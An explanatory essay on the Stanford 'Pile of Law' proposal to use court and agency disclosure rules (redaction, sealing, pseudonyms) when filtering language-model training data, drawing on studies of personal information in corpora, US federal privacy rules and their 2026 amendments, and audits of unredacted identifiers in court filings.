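# Using legal disclosure rules to decide what belongs in AI training data

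## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Courts, agencies and legislatures write a great deal about identifiable people, and in most democracies the public has a right to read much of it. These bodies have developed disclosure norms, which are rules and settled practices on what to publish, withhold or alter before publication. A judge may use a child's initials in a ruling. A benefits board may post a decision that includes the claimant's medical history but omits their name.

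In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) argued that people who choose training text for language models should borrow the decisions of courts and agencies about private and offensive material. Until then, they had relied on filters they devised themselves. The group also released a large collection of legal documents, the Pile of Law, so that others could study those decisions or train software to imitate them.

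### How a training corpus comes together

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, called its pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at more than 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. The archive can include almost anything on the open web, but it excludes pages behind a login and so misses a lot of social media.

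Few developers document what they do next, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the process. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and applied heuristic filters (rules of thumb) to remove pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English. This removed about 85 per cent of the documents. Two thirds of the remainder were exact copies. After removing these, along with near-copies and recurring boilerplate, the team had 9.7 billion documents. Classifiers sorted these by topic and quality. The team favoured higher-scoring text in its final mix and added scientific papers, code and mathematics. The mix contained about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), three quarters of them from web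 pages.

Nobody reads a corpus like that. At one page a second, the 3.15 billion web pages in the final mix would take a century. And none of the steps above looks for private information. A well-written page with somebody's home address and diagnosis on it is, as far as these rules go, a good page. (The team did screen its academic PDFs for personal details, with a method rather closer in spirit to the Stanford proposal.)

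### What gets in

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) gives reasonable estimates of how much personal information is in the Pile, an open corpus from 2020 that is unrelated to the Pile of Law despite the similar name. The researchers searched the whole corpus for text shaped like an e-mail address, a US phone number or an IP address (the number that locates a device on the internet). They then checked a sample of the matches by hand and reduced the totals by the share of false matches. They estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million e-mail addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and about 300,000 phone numbers. Roughly four in five apparent phone numbers were something else. For example, 2147483647, a constant common in computer code, has ten digits and starts with 214, a Dallas area code.

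All of these are personal identifiers, details that single out a person, but they are not necessarily sensitive. Henderson and colleagues use a separate term, "potentially sensitive information", for information that could violate someone's privacy interests. A lawyer's office address, for example, identifies the lawyer but is not sensitive. A pattern that matches phone numbers cannot distinguish a pizzeria's number from that of a woman hiding from her former husband. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a web-scraped collection of images and captions, counts a sample as identifying if it contains a face or a name, but avoids the legal term "personal data" for its findings because some privacy laws exclude information that is already widely accessible.

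Private text can become public by an official route, as the Enron e-mails in the Pile did. Employees of the energy company wrote these messages, about half a million in all, as ordinary office mail, and a US federal regulator published them while investigating the firm. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that 86,689 e-mail addresses and 27,262 phone numbers appear in both the original messages and the Pile's version.

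Offensive text gets into training data just as easily, and it is harder to measure because people disagree about what is offensive. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. They separated "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it, as a news report on a riot does. Toxic pages made up 4.1 per cent of Common Crawl, 2.1 per cent of C4 and 3.9 per cent of FineWeb. These figures are rough, because the method missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a test set that experts had labelled. Topical pages made up 10.6 per cent of FineWeb, so a filter that confuses discussing harm with promoting it would remove nearly three useful pages there for every toxic one.

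### Why it matters once a model has learned from it

A home address on an obscure web page does limited damage as long as few people come across it. A model trained on that page can expose the address to more people, because models can memorise training text, storing it in such a way that someone can extract it. Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checking whether it produces the other 50 word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes this test and shows that extraction remains a risk even in commercial systems with safeguards against it.

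Subramani and colleagues ran a version of the test on personal details. They took 483 hand-checked items from the Pile, gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text before each item, and examined what the models produced next. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, including close to 20 per cent of the e-mail addresses. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent of the items.

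Some of those hits may be good guesses. If the preceding text gives a person's name and employer, a model can often work out the e-mail address. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a verbatim match proves nothing about memorization until it is compared with the model's success on similar text it never saw, and the 13.6 per cent figure comes without that comparison. The difference matters to anyone building a filter, because deleting an address from the corpus stops a model from memorizing it but does little to stop the model from guessing it.

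### What corpus builders did about it in 2022

Henderson and colleagues surveyed five corpora behind the prominent models of the day and found that none of them had a filter for private information. What the builders did filter for was quality and, in some cases, obscenity:

- CCNet, from Facebook, ranked web pages by how closely their wording resembled Wikipedia's.
- For C4, Google dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms.
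- OpenAI chose the web text for GPT-3 with a classifier that favoured pages resembling a set of reference texts it trusted.
- DeepMind, for its model Gopher, used Google's SafeSearch filter against explicit content, plus rules on length and repetition.
- EleutherAI, which made the Pile, relied largely on its choice of 22 component collections.

The Stanford group complained that such methods were ad hoc and ignored context. For example, the C4 word list removes both a page that uses a slur to insult someone and a court opinion that quotes the slur as evidence of discrimination, because both contain the same word. The survey describes practices in 2022. Subramani and colleagues note that the builders of two other corpora, ROOTS and Dolma, did filter for personal details, though with patterns much like the ones Subramani and colleagues used.

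### Four ways to keep something back

Lawyers have a more varied set of tools than a list of banned words, and four of them come up constantly in what follows.

*Sealing* closes a whole document or case file to the public, by order or by law. Many American states seal adoption files, so an outsider cannot read any of the papers.

*Redaction* removes particular words or numbers from a document that stays public. A bank statement filed as evidence might show only the last four digits of the account number.

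*Pseudonymisation* replaces a person's name with initials or an invented name. Norma McCorvey, for example, sued as "Jane Roe" in *Roe v. Wade*.

*Expungement* deletes or closes a criminal record that was lawfully public, usually after a set time. Someone with an old conviction for a minor drug offence may be able to have the court clear it. An employer who then asks the court will find nothing, but a company that copied the record before it was cleared will still have it.

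### The argument for borrowing

When Stanford Law School reported on the project, Mark Krass, one of the two lead authors, asked, "why not import those standards into the machine learning environment?" The argument for doing so has four steps, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

The proposal starts from the observation that courts and agencies already face a problem similar to that of people who build training corpora. Open records let the public check on judges and let other litigants learn the law, but they also expose the people named in them, so someone has to weigh the benefits against the harm for each document. For a corpus builder, every filter strict enough to protect people also removes text that a model could usefully learn from.

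The next step in the argument is that courts and agencies work out their rules through public deliberation. In the United States, committees circulate draft court rules for comment, judges give reasons when they seal a file, and higher courts can overrule them. A developer's word list has not been through a comparable process. This argument is more about legitimacy than quality, so it would carry some weight even if the word list worked better. But it depends on the deliberation having taken place. The Enron e-mails are an awkward case because an official body decided to publish them and the senders had little say.

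The paper concludes from this that legal rules can serve as minimum standards. It calls the rules neither optimal nor uniform, because courts make mistakes, and countries (and courts within one country) disagree. If a court would have to black out an account number, someone who assembles training text should do at least as much. The further claim that whatever a court publishes is fit for training would need a separate argument.

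The last step, which makes this a machine-learning proposal, is to learn from the decisions recorded in legal text. A judge may write "Jane Doe" in one opinion and a full name in the next, and the facts in each opinion offer clues to why. With enough examples, a model might learn to predict when a name should be removed, and could then apply what it learned to text no judge has reviewed. Henderson and colleagues present this as a research direction, with some first experiments. The earlier steps don't depend on its success. For example, a developer can cut account numbers to four digits with a few lines of code, without training a model.

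### The Pile of Law

The collection that came with the paper held about 256 GB of mostly English text from 35 sources. It has grown since. The *Dataset Card for Pile of Law*, the project's own documentation, gives 291.5 GiB as of January 2023 (a GiB is slightly more than a GB). Added together by source, the file sizes show how much of it comes from courts:

| Source | Size (GiB) | Share of the whole |
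|---|---|---|
| US court opinions | 92 | 31% |
| Docket entries and filings in US federal courts | 63 | 22% |
| Patent office letters to applicants (new in 2023) | 45 | 15% |
| Contracts from the Atticus Project | 36 | 13% |
| Veterans' benefits appeals | 17 | 6% |
| Contracts filed with the US securities regulator | 12 | 4% |

The rest includes statutes, congressional hearings, European Court of Human Rights judgments, Canadian decisions and the letters of the American founders. The sources were chosen for three purposes: legal knowledge, how to form arguments, and standards for privacy filtering. According to the paper, court opinions provide legal knowledge and privacy standards, while transcripts and filings mostly show how people argue.

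Henderson and colleagues attach a filtering norm to each source, and these norms differ in what they protect. Lawyers who file papers in a federal civil case must shorten Social Security numbers, reduce birth dates to the year and give children's names as initials, but adults usually appear under their full names. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, by contrast, removes the veteran's name but leaves long medical histories. Companies that file contracts with the securities regulator may black out certain commercial terms, which protects business secrets but has little to do with personal privacy. On r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum also in the collection, people ask about their divorces and evictions under invented usernames, subject to the forum's rules and its volunteer moderators.

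The authors left nearly all of this text unchanged, partly because a model would have to learn from the differences between sources, and a uniform filter would have erased them. In the dataset card, they also say that government bodies have already filtered the material, weighing the harm of each disclosure against the benefit of transparency. For court opinions, that fairly describes what the system is meant to do. It does not cover the Reddit posts, the websites' terms of service or the students' exam outlines, which no court or agency reviewed. It also asks more of legal rules than the minimum-standards argument supports, because it treats a court's decision to publish a text as the reason to leave it alone.

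The authors released the data with a request that nobody host it where search engines can index it, a condition they took from CourtListener, the free archive that supplied the opinions and dockets. This preserves some of what lawyers call practical obscurity, the protection a public record has because it is hard to find. Anyone who finds particularly harmful material can ask the original publisher to take it down and then notify the maintainers, who promise to remove it from their copy.

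## What do American courts and agencies withhold, and why?

Every federal circuit in the United States (a division of the appeals courts) recognises a strong presumption of public access to court records, as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out in *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure*, an August 2026 letter to the courts' rule-drafters. A written rule keeps a few kinds of information, such as bank account numbers, out of the public file in nearly every case. Anyone who wants to keep out other facts has to persuade a judge that there is a good reason to do so.

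This openness exposed people less when court files were on paper. A bankruptcy file might contain a family's debts, address and Social Security number, but a stranger had to go to the courthouse and ask for it. Putting the files online removed most of this practical obscurity.

In September 2001 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, decided that the public should generally be able to read online whatever it could read at the courthouse, provided that certain "personal data identifiers" stayed out of the public file. The E-Government Act of 2002 then required the Supreme Court to make rules protecting privacy and security in electronic filings. The Act also called for uniform treatment as far as practicable and, as the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) explains, a report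 to Congress every two years on whether the rules are adequate. The rules took effect on 1 December 2007, one for each kind of trial-level case: Civil Rule 5.2, Criminal Rule 49.1 and Bankruptcy Rule 9037. An appeal follows the rule that applied to the original case.

PACER, the federal courts' online records service, publishes the civil rule with its drafters' notes. According to the notes, the privacy problem comes from electronic availability, so the rule also covers paper filings, which most courts scan. The documents had not changed, but the drafters reconsidered them because the public could now reach them more easily. A developer who copies public records into a training corpus may again change how easily the public can reach them.

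### The fixed rules

The three rules have nearly the same list of identifiers, and for each one they set out how much may remain in the public version of a document. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) shows the current wording alongside proposed changes. The current limits are:

| Identifier | Civil Rule 5.2 | Criminal Rule 49.1 | Bankruptcy Rule 9037 |
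|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security or individual taxpayer number | Last four digits | Last four digits | Last four digits |
| Birth date | Year | Year | Year |
| Name of a minor | Initials | Initials | Initials, unless the minor is the debtor |
| Financial account number | Last four digits | Last four digits | Last four digits |
| Home address | No limit | City and state | No limit |

Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers treat these rules as a minimum. They also write that no jurisdiction they examined normally permits the publication of birth dates or identity numbers. That slightly overstates the American position, since American rules allow the birth year and the last four digits of an identity number to remain. A filter that copied the rules exactly would shorten these items and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

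The rules apply even to information that is already public. Henderson and colleagues note that a lawyer has to shorten a litigant's birth date whether or not it appears elsewhere. If a developer borrows this rule, finding a Social Security number on a public web page is no reason to keep it in the corpus.

The person who files a document must redact it, and the court clerk does not have to check it. The drafters wrote the filer's responsibility into the civil rule after an association of federal magistrate judges asked them to. Relying on filers weakens the claim in the Pile of Law's documentation that government bodies have already filtered its contents. Lawyers, or litigants without lawyers, applied a public body's redaction rule to the court filings in the collection, and the court may not have checked their work.

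The list of identifiers is also short. It omits driver's licence numbers and alien registration numbers, which the immigration authorities assign, though the drafters' notes mention that a judge might protect them by order in a particular case. The rules also do not cover medical conditions, e-mail addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses. The last three are the kinds of personal detail that Subramani and colleagues searched for in the Pile. A developer who replaced a typical web filter with Rule 5.2 would start protecting birth dates and children's names but stop protecting e-mail addresses.

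Some documents are exempt from redaction altogether. In civil cases the main exemptions are:

- the record of a proceeding before a government agency;
- the official record of a state-court proceeding;
- the record of any court, if the redaction requirement did not apply to it when somebody first filed it;
- an account number that identifies property the government is trying to seize;
- papers from prisoners and other detainees who challenge their detention without a lawyer.

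The criminal rule adds arrest and search warrants, charging documents with their supporting affidavits, and papers from before any charge. The bankruptcy rule is a little stricter about agency records, because a creditor who attaches one to a proof of claim (a statement of what the debtor owes) has to redact it.

The exemption for detainees is a small example of the public deliberation that Henderson and colleagues emphasize. The published draft exempted every filing in these cases. After the comment period, the drafters narrowed the exemption to people without lawyers, so lawyers for both detainees and the government have to redact. Cost is probably one reason for the exemptions for existing records. When the committee for the appellate rules considered requiring redaction of such material on appeal, the Department of Justice objected that going through the appendices would be expensive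 and difficult, and the committee put the idea off for further study. An exemption is a poor guide to how sensitive the exempt text is, since a state-court file can contain the same Social Security number as the complaint attached to it.

People also waive the protection for their own information if they file it unredacted and not under seal. The drafters' notes explain that a person may decide the privacy isn't worth the burden of redaction, and that someone who files unredacted information by mistake can ask the court for help. When a bankruptcy court receives a request to redact a filing, it must immediately restrict access to the original. If it grants the request, the clerk puts a redacted copy in the file.

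A filer who redacts a document can still give the court an unredacted copy under seal. A neater method is the reference list, in which the filer replaces each redacted item with its own label and gives the court a sealed key. Suppose a fraud complaint describes money moving through six accounts. Labels such as "Account A" and "Account B" let the public follow the money without seeing the account numbers. A corpus builder could use similar labels instead of deleting the numbers, so that the training data would still show which transfers involved the same account.

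### Files that are public only at the courthouse

Courts treat Social Security benefit appeals and immigration cases differently. The files are numerous and often contain long medical histories or accounts of persecution, so the rule-makers left them unredacted and restricted online access. The parties and their lawyers can read the whole file online. Everyone else can read only the docket (the court's list of what has happened in the case) and the judge's decisions online, but can read the whole file at the courthouse, including on its public computer terminal.

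This practical obscurity is deliberate, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to learn disclosure norms from legal text, because the text doesn't show the restriction. If somebody copied one of these files at the courthouse and posted it online, a filter that checked the text would find a named person's detailed medical history and no sign that a court had ever restricted it. To respect the rule, a developer would need to know where each document came from and who could read it there.

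The judges' decisions weaken this protection because they often repeat the medical facts. The courts send them to GovInfo, the federal government's document site, and they appear in search results. In 2018 and again in 2023, the Judicial Conference's committee on court administration recommended that judges refer to private parties in these cases by first name and last initial, such as "Maria G." The courts' administrative office has also built a tool, EasyFix, that replaces the names in the case information accompanying an opinion with "Unavailable".

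Judges do not have to follow the recommendation, and most of these opinions still contain full names. The committee that made it has asked for a legal analysis of whether the advice is consistent with case law on public access, according to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure. For now, whether a disability claimant appears in a corpus of court opinions under a full name or as "Maria G." depends on the judge. If a model were trained to predict when courts shorten a name, its predictions would reflect the habits of individual judges as well as the sensitivity of the facts.

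### What the 2026 amendments would change

In August 2026 the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure published amendments to all three rules for comment. The amendments originated in a 2022 suggestion from Senator Ron Wyden about Social Security numbers and a 2024 suggestion from the Department of Justice about children's names. The public can comment until 15 February 2027. The amendments then need approval from several committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block them. The earliest they could take effect is 1 December 2028.

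The first change removes Social Security numbers entirely from public filings in civil and criminal cases. The drafters concluded that even four digits are useful to identity thieves, and that neither prosecutors nor defendants need them in the public file. Part of their evidence was a research memorandum on how criminals could misuse the digits, which they left out of their published papers to avoid providing "a roadmap for misuse".

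Bankruptcy is an exception. The courts' research arm surveyed trustees, creditors' lawyers, tax authorities and others, and found that they need the last four digits to match a filing to the right person. Bankruptcy Rule 9037 would therefore keep them, although a separate amendment, further along in the process, would drop them from most notices sent out in bankruptcy cases. A developer who wants a single rule for a whole corpus will have to choose between keeping the digits and removing them. Removing them seems the obvious choice, because training a language model doesn't require matching filings to people.

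The amendments also extend full redaction to other taxpayer numbers, including the employer identification number, which businesses use with the tax authorities. This number shows how a harmless identifier can become sensitive. In 2004, a member of the rule-makers' subcommittee said people used it only for filing taxes, and the rule-makers left it off the list of numbers to redact. Businesses now also use it to open bank accounts and apply for credit. Treasury investigators found 277,624 stolen employer numbers on individual tax returns for 2011, which claimed $2.2 billion in fraudulent refunds. The Department of Justice still preferred not to require redaction of these numbers, saying it had found no evidence of fraud with them. The committee for the criminal rules disagreed, partly because families who employ domestic workers have these numbers too. A filter with a fixed list of sensitive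 numbers would need similar review from time to time.

Pseudonyms would replace children's initials in all three kinds of case. The Department of Justice had warned that people who sexually exploit children sometimes monitor federal criminal filings to identify and contact victims. Initials make this easier, particularly if the filing also names the adults around the child. Two lawyers' associations also asked for the pseudonyms to be gender-neutral. The drafters recommend this where feasible but do not require it, because the evidence used to prove some offences makes it impractical.

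The rules protect minors but do not mention people who turn eighteen during a case. Judges have been filling this gap with orders in individual cases, and the committees hope the public comments will show whether the rules should cover these people.

The last change makes explicit that the rules cover exhibits and attachments. The courts' researchers had found that most unredacted Social Security numbers appear in them, often in tax records, bank statements and payroll documents. The change is more a reminder than a new duty. The Northern District of California's notice to filers, *Privacy Protections Under the Federal Rules*, already says that Rule 5.2 applies to every document they submit, including exhibits.

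The amendments show the process working roughly as Henderson and colleagues describe it, but they also mean that developers who borrow from the law are relying on a minimum standard that can change. A developer who followed the 2022 paper and kept the last four digits of Social Security numbers would be applying a standard that the rule-makers now consider too weak, though it may still be in force until late 2028.

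### When a judge has to decide

A party who wants to keep anything beyond the fixed list secret has to ask. A judge can order extra redactions or limit online access for good cause. Sealing a document usually takes a stronger reason. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a party generally has to show "compelling reasons". According to Public Justice, a legal non-profit, that standard presumptively applies to most judicial records under a 2016 decision, *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group*.

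Much of the trouble comes from documents that start out private. Before a trial, the two sides exchange large numbers of papers in a process called discovery, but they don't file most of them with the court. Judges often sign a blanket protective order that lets each side mark its papers confidential. When one side attaches some of these papers to a motion, they become part of the court record, which the public is presumed free to read. The American Association for Justice and Public Justice's *Proposed Amendment to FRCP 5 (Filings Under Seal)*, a 2025 letter to the rule-makers, asks for a rule making clear that sealing requires more justification than a blanket protective order does. For instance, a car maker's internal memo about faulty brakes might properly stay confidential during discovery, but if a judge relies on it to dismiss an injured driver's claim, the public has a much stronger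 argument for seeing it.

Local rules often give judges and lawyers little help in deciding what to seal. A study by David Ardia, excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), found that only eleven federal districts (12 per cent) have a specific sealing standard for civil cases that reflects their own circuit's requirements, and only six have one for criminal cases. Local rules often don't mention alternatives to sealing, such as redacting a few lines, or require the judge to identify the harm in the particular case. According to Public Justice, none of California's four federal districts has a rule that identifies when the "compelling reasons" standard applies, and only the Northern District's rule specifies what parties have to establish.

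Whether to write a national standard for sealing court documents has been an open question for years. Volokh and Wilson (2020), in *F.R.C.P., Proposed Rule 5.3*, drafted a rule that would keep all documents open unless a rule, a statute or a judge closed them, and would make motions to seal "disfavored and discouraged". The committee for the civil rules asked that year whether sealing problems were widespread enough to justify a national rule. In 2026, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom and others sent the committee a proposal arguing that they were. They examined more than two million civil dockets and read over 600 sealing orders, and report that trial judges apply a lower standard than their circuits announce.

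According to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a subcommittee has spent several years evaluating proposals to specify that a protective order covering discovery does not by itself justify filing under seal. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) had a possible national standard on its January agenda, but the drafts published in August do not include one.

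This makes sealing poorly suited to the borrowing Henderson and colleagues have in mind. They concede that the standards suffer from inconsistency and misuse. Sealed documents are also missing from any public corpus, so a model can learn at most from the sealing order and whatever the docket reveals.

Pseudonyms are more promising, because the text survives and only the name changes. Adults normally have to sue under their own names. In *Femedeer v. Haun* (2000), the Tenth Circuit adopted a test from the Eleventh Circuit that reserves anonymity for exceptional cases of three kinds:

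- the case involves highly sensitive and personal matters;
- the person would be in real danger of physical harm;
- revealing the person's identity would cause the very injury the lawsuit is about.

An example of the last kind would be someone suing to stop an employer from revealing that he has HIV. Embarrassment alone does not justify anonymity. The judge weighs the reasons for anonymity against the public's interest in open proceedings, and considers whether the person is a victim, a witness or a party. Courts generally let people who allege sexual assault use pseudonyms, according to Henderson and colleagues. Courts are also more willing to grant anonymity to people who were children at the time of the events. In *Ricketts v. Titusville Area School District* (2025), the Third Circuit noted that minors who become adults during a lawsuit may be able to justify continued redactions.

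No pattern-matching program can apply a test like this, because whether somebody is in real danger depends on who is looking for them, and the opinion may describe that in a single sentence far from the name. But opinions often do include this information, along with the judge's reasons, so the Stanford group's proposed model could learn from them.

### What agencies do differently

Government agencies decide far more individual claims than courts do, and they tend to be more protective of the people involved. Henderson and colleagues report that the Department of Justice exempts immigration applications from public scrutiny because of privacy concerns, and that applications for Social Security disability benefits are exempt for the same reason. Agencies are generally not bound by the strict privacy law that covers American hospitals and health insurers, so much of this protection depends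 on each agency's own rules and habits.

The differences make sense given why each body publishes. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which leaves out veterans' names, publishes its decisions so that veterans and their advisers can see how it treats conditions such as hearing loss. They need the medical history for this, but not the name. A court case is a public dispute between parties, and American courts treat the parties' identities as part of what the public is entitled to know.

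A single claim can pass through both systems. While a woman's disability application is with the Social Security Administration, outsiders cannot read it. If the agency turns her down and she sues in federal court, her medical records go into the court file unredacted, where anyone at the courthouse can read them. The judge's opinion then goes online, quite possibly with her full name in it. Her illness is as sensitive as it was before, but it has been exposed because she asked for review by a court, which has a stronger commitment to openness than the agency.

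Agencies can also apply different disclosure rules to the same kind of number. The tax authorities will not normally release an employer identification number without the holder's consent, but public companies and tax-exempt organisations have to publish theirs. A developer will therefore find at least two rules, and which one applies depends on whether the holder is, for example, a listed company or a family that employs a nanny. The developer cannot tell this from the number alone.

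### One filing, line by line

Suppose that a woman called Ruth Okafor sues her son's school district in federal court for failing to accommodate his epilepsy. The case and everyone in it are invented. Her lawyer's first draft of the complaint contains more personal detail than it needs, and attaches a custody order from an earlier case in state court. The rules would treat the draft as follows, if no judge ordered anything further:

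| In the draft | Public version today | Public version under the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Okafor | No change | No change |
| born 14 March 1984 | born 1984 | born 1984 |
| of 27 Alder Street, Dayton, Ohio | No change | No change |
| Social Security number 000-12-3456 | number ending 3456 | Number removed |
| driver's licence RV551208 | No change | No change |
| mother of Daniel Okafor, aged nine | mother of D.O., aged nine | mother of Robin Roe, aged nine |
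| who has epilepsy | No change | No change |
| paid a tutor from account 00482915 | from account ending 2915 | from account ending 2915 |
| the tutor's employer number, 00-1234567 | No change | Number removed |
| Exhibit A: state custody order naming Daniel in full | No change | No change |

A program could make several of these edits by searching for patterns of digits. The birth date is harder to identify because the complaint will contain many other dates. To treat Daniel's name correctly, the program has to determine that he is a child. The draft says so, but a school report attached as another exhibit might mention only that he is in fourth grade.

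The rules don't require the removal of some details that the family would probably most like to keep private. The child's epilepsy would stay in the record, and so would the home address, though a criminal filing would give only "Dayton, Ohio". A developer who adopted Rule 5.2 as a minimum and removed nothing more would train a model on a named woman's street address and her child's medical condition. Henderson and colleagues do want developers to make further judgements in context, but the example shows how much privacy would depend on those judgements.

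The pseudonym also doesn't hide Daniel very well, because anyone who knows Ruth Okafor knows who her nine-year-old son is. Her lawyer could ask the judge to let her sue under a pseudonym too, arguing that her own name identifies a child with a medical condition. She might succeed, given how courts treat minors, but she would have to make the argument, and the judge would weigh it against the public's interest in knowing who is suing a school district.

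The custody order is a bigger problem. As the official record of a state-court proceeding, it is exempt from redaction, and the drafters of the 2026 amendments confirm that the exemptions still apply to exhibits. The lawyer could write "Robin Roe" throughout the complaint and still attach a document with Daniel's full name on its first page without breaking the rule. To keep the name out of the public file, she would have to redact the exhibit voluntarily, ask the judge for a protective order, or get permission to file it under seal.

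## How well do courts follow their own privacy rules?

Henderson and colleagues describe each part of the Pile of Law as "already filtered for privacy" under the law of the place it came from. They acknowledge that some sensitive material may have escaped official scrutiny, but they don't estimate how much. If filers often ignore the redaction rules, a developer who uses court records without further filtering will copy the filers' mistakes into the training data, and a model trained to imitate those records will learn the mistakes too.

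The best evidence is the Federal Judicial Center's *Unredacted Personally Identifiable Information in Federal Court PACER Documents* (2026). The Center, the research arm of the federal courts, did the study at the request of the Judicial Conference's committee on court administration. The researchers gathered nearly 4.7 million PACER documents from 37 randomly chosen days in 2022. They used text mining to find possible identifiers and also reviewed documents by hand. Searching for digits alone would have produced many false matches, as it did with phone numbers in the Pile.

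### Social Security numbers

The researchers found 22,391 unredacted Social Security or individual taxpayer numbers in 4,524 documents. About one document in a thousand contained such a number, and those that did had five on average. The Law Reporters' *US Judiciary Moves to Bolster Privacy Protections in Federal Court Filings* reports that 8,300 people were affected.

Some of these numbers were there lawfully. The Center classed 72 per cent as apparent breaches and 22 per cent as exempt. In the other 6 per cent, people had waived the protection by filing their own information. An identity thief can use an exempt number as easily as any other. The rule is also hard to learn from examples, because lawful and unlawful numbers look the same on the page.

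Filers may be getting better at redacting these numbers. In his 2022 letter to the Chief Justice, Wyden cited an earlier study in which the Center found Social Security numbers in 5,437 of 3.9 million documents from one month of 2013, or about one in 720. The rate in the newer study was one in 1,040. The newer count also includes taxpayer numbers, so the real improvement could be slightly larger, but a single month is a weak basis for comparison.

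Although the rules were drafted publicly, the courts did not report regularly to Congress on how well they worked. According to Wyden's letter, the courts were supposed to report every two years but had produced only three reports by mid-2022, in 2009, 2011 and June 2022. The last came after an eleven-year gap, five months after Wyden's office asked for copies of the earlier ones.

The figure of one exposed document in a thousand does not show how often filers obey the rule, because most court filings, such as a two-page request for more time, never had a Social Security number in them. To measure compliance, researchers would also have to count the numbers that filers shortened correctly. If, for illustration, one draft in fifty contained a Social Security number, one exposed document in a thousand would mean that filers failed in 5 per cent of the cases where they had something to redact.

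### Black boxes with text underneath

About a third of the exposed numbers were failed redactions. This can happen because a PDF stores its text separately from the shapes drawn on top. If a paralegal covers a number with a black rectangle, the digits may still be in the file, where anyone can copy them.

Failed redactions of this kind do more damage in a training corpus than on a screen. A person who opens the file sees a black bar and would have to look for the number underneath. A program that extracts the text for a corpus usually ignores the bar and copies the number in full, so a model would be trained on it as if the filer had chosen to leave it in.

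Most of the exposed numbers are in exhibits, particularly financial papers, which often concern people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. Henderson and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that litigants have "ample notice" of what will become public and can challenge decisions about anonymity. That is a fair point about the person who brings the case, but a warehouse worker whose Social Security number is in a former employer's payroll exhibit may never hear of the case.

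It would be convenient to blame people who represent themselves. The courts' committee asked the Center to look at their filings in particular, along with creditors' claims in bankruptcy, cases moved from state courts and a few other types. But waivers made up only 6 per cent of the total, so people who expose their own numbers explain little of the problem. (They can also expose other people's numbers, which a waiver doesn't cover.)

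### Birth dates, addresses and children

In the district courts, which hold federal trials, about 85 documents in 10,000 contained an unredacted birth date, compared with about 12 in 10,000 for Social Security numbers. One likely reason is that people recognise a Social Security number as sensitive, while a birth date looks like any other date. Birth dates also routinely appear at the top of medical records, police reports and school forms, which lawyers attach as exhibits.

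The Center's researchers also looked for home addresses in criminal cases and for the names of minors, which are both harder to check than a nine-digit number. A home address that breaks the rule in a criminal filing is lawful in a civil one, so a reviewer has to know the type of case. A child's name looks like an adult's, and the only clue to the child's age may be on another page or in another document. Any count of exposed children is therefore likely to miss some, and an automatic filter would have the same difficulty.

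### Names that judges are free to print

Judges are advised, but not required, to shorten names in Social Security and immigration opinions. The Center found full names in 71 per cent of the district courts' Social Security opinions and orders, and in 94 per cent of those in immigration cases.

Asylum seekers, like disability claimants who sue, can lose an agency's privacy protection by going to court, even when the judge breaks no rule. Henderson and colleagues note that federal regulations generally bar officials from disclosing information about asylum claims. Suppose a man applies for asylum because his family has threatened to kill him for being gay. The immigration authorities keep his application confidential. He then asks a federal district court to release him from detention, and the judge's order describes his history under his full name. His family could find the order with a web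 search.

The 94 per cent figure covers more than asylum seekers. District courts also hear complaints about slow visa applications, for example, where a full name may do little harm. Someone who loses an asylum claim before the immigration authorities' own appeal board normally goes straight to a federal appeals court, which the figure does not cover. Still, a model trained on district court opinions would learn that judges print immigrants' names almost every time, the opposite of what the courts' own committee advises.

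The advice gives limited protection even when judges follow it. U.S. Courts' *Privacy Concern Regarding Social Security and Immigration Opinions*, the memo that made the recommendation, concedes that a determined person could still identify the party from the docket sheet and other documents on PACER. The committee aimed only to make people harder to find. A corpus that combines opinions with docket entries, as the Pile of Law does, may contain both the shortened name and the full one.

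Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that readers might identify a pseudonymous litigant from the details of the case, but they reply that litigants still get the protection the law entitles them to. This answer works for the asylum seeker, whose name the judge was free to print, but not for the people behind the 72 per cent of exposed numbers, who were apparently entitled to a redaction and did not get one.

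### A rough estimate for the Pile of Law

The Pile of Law has about 2 million documents from federal court dockets. If they contained personal identifiers at the same rate as the district court documents in the Center's study, about 2,400 would have an unredacted Social Security number and about 17,000 an unredacted birth date.

These figures give only a sense of scale. The Stanford group took the documents from RECAP, a public archive of court papers that PACER users have bought and shared. People tend to buy papers from cases that interest them, so the archive is not at all a random sample. Its users also can't open most of the restricted Social Security and immigration files online. The group's documents go back to 2018, while the Center looked only at 2022.

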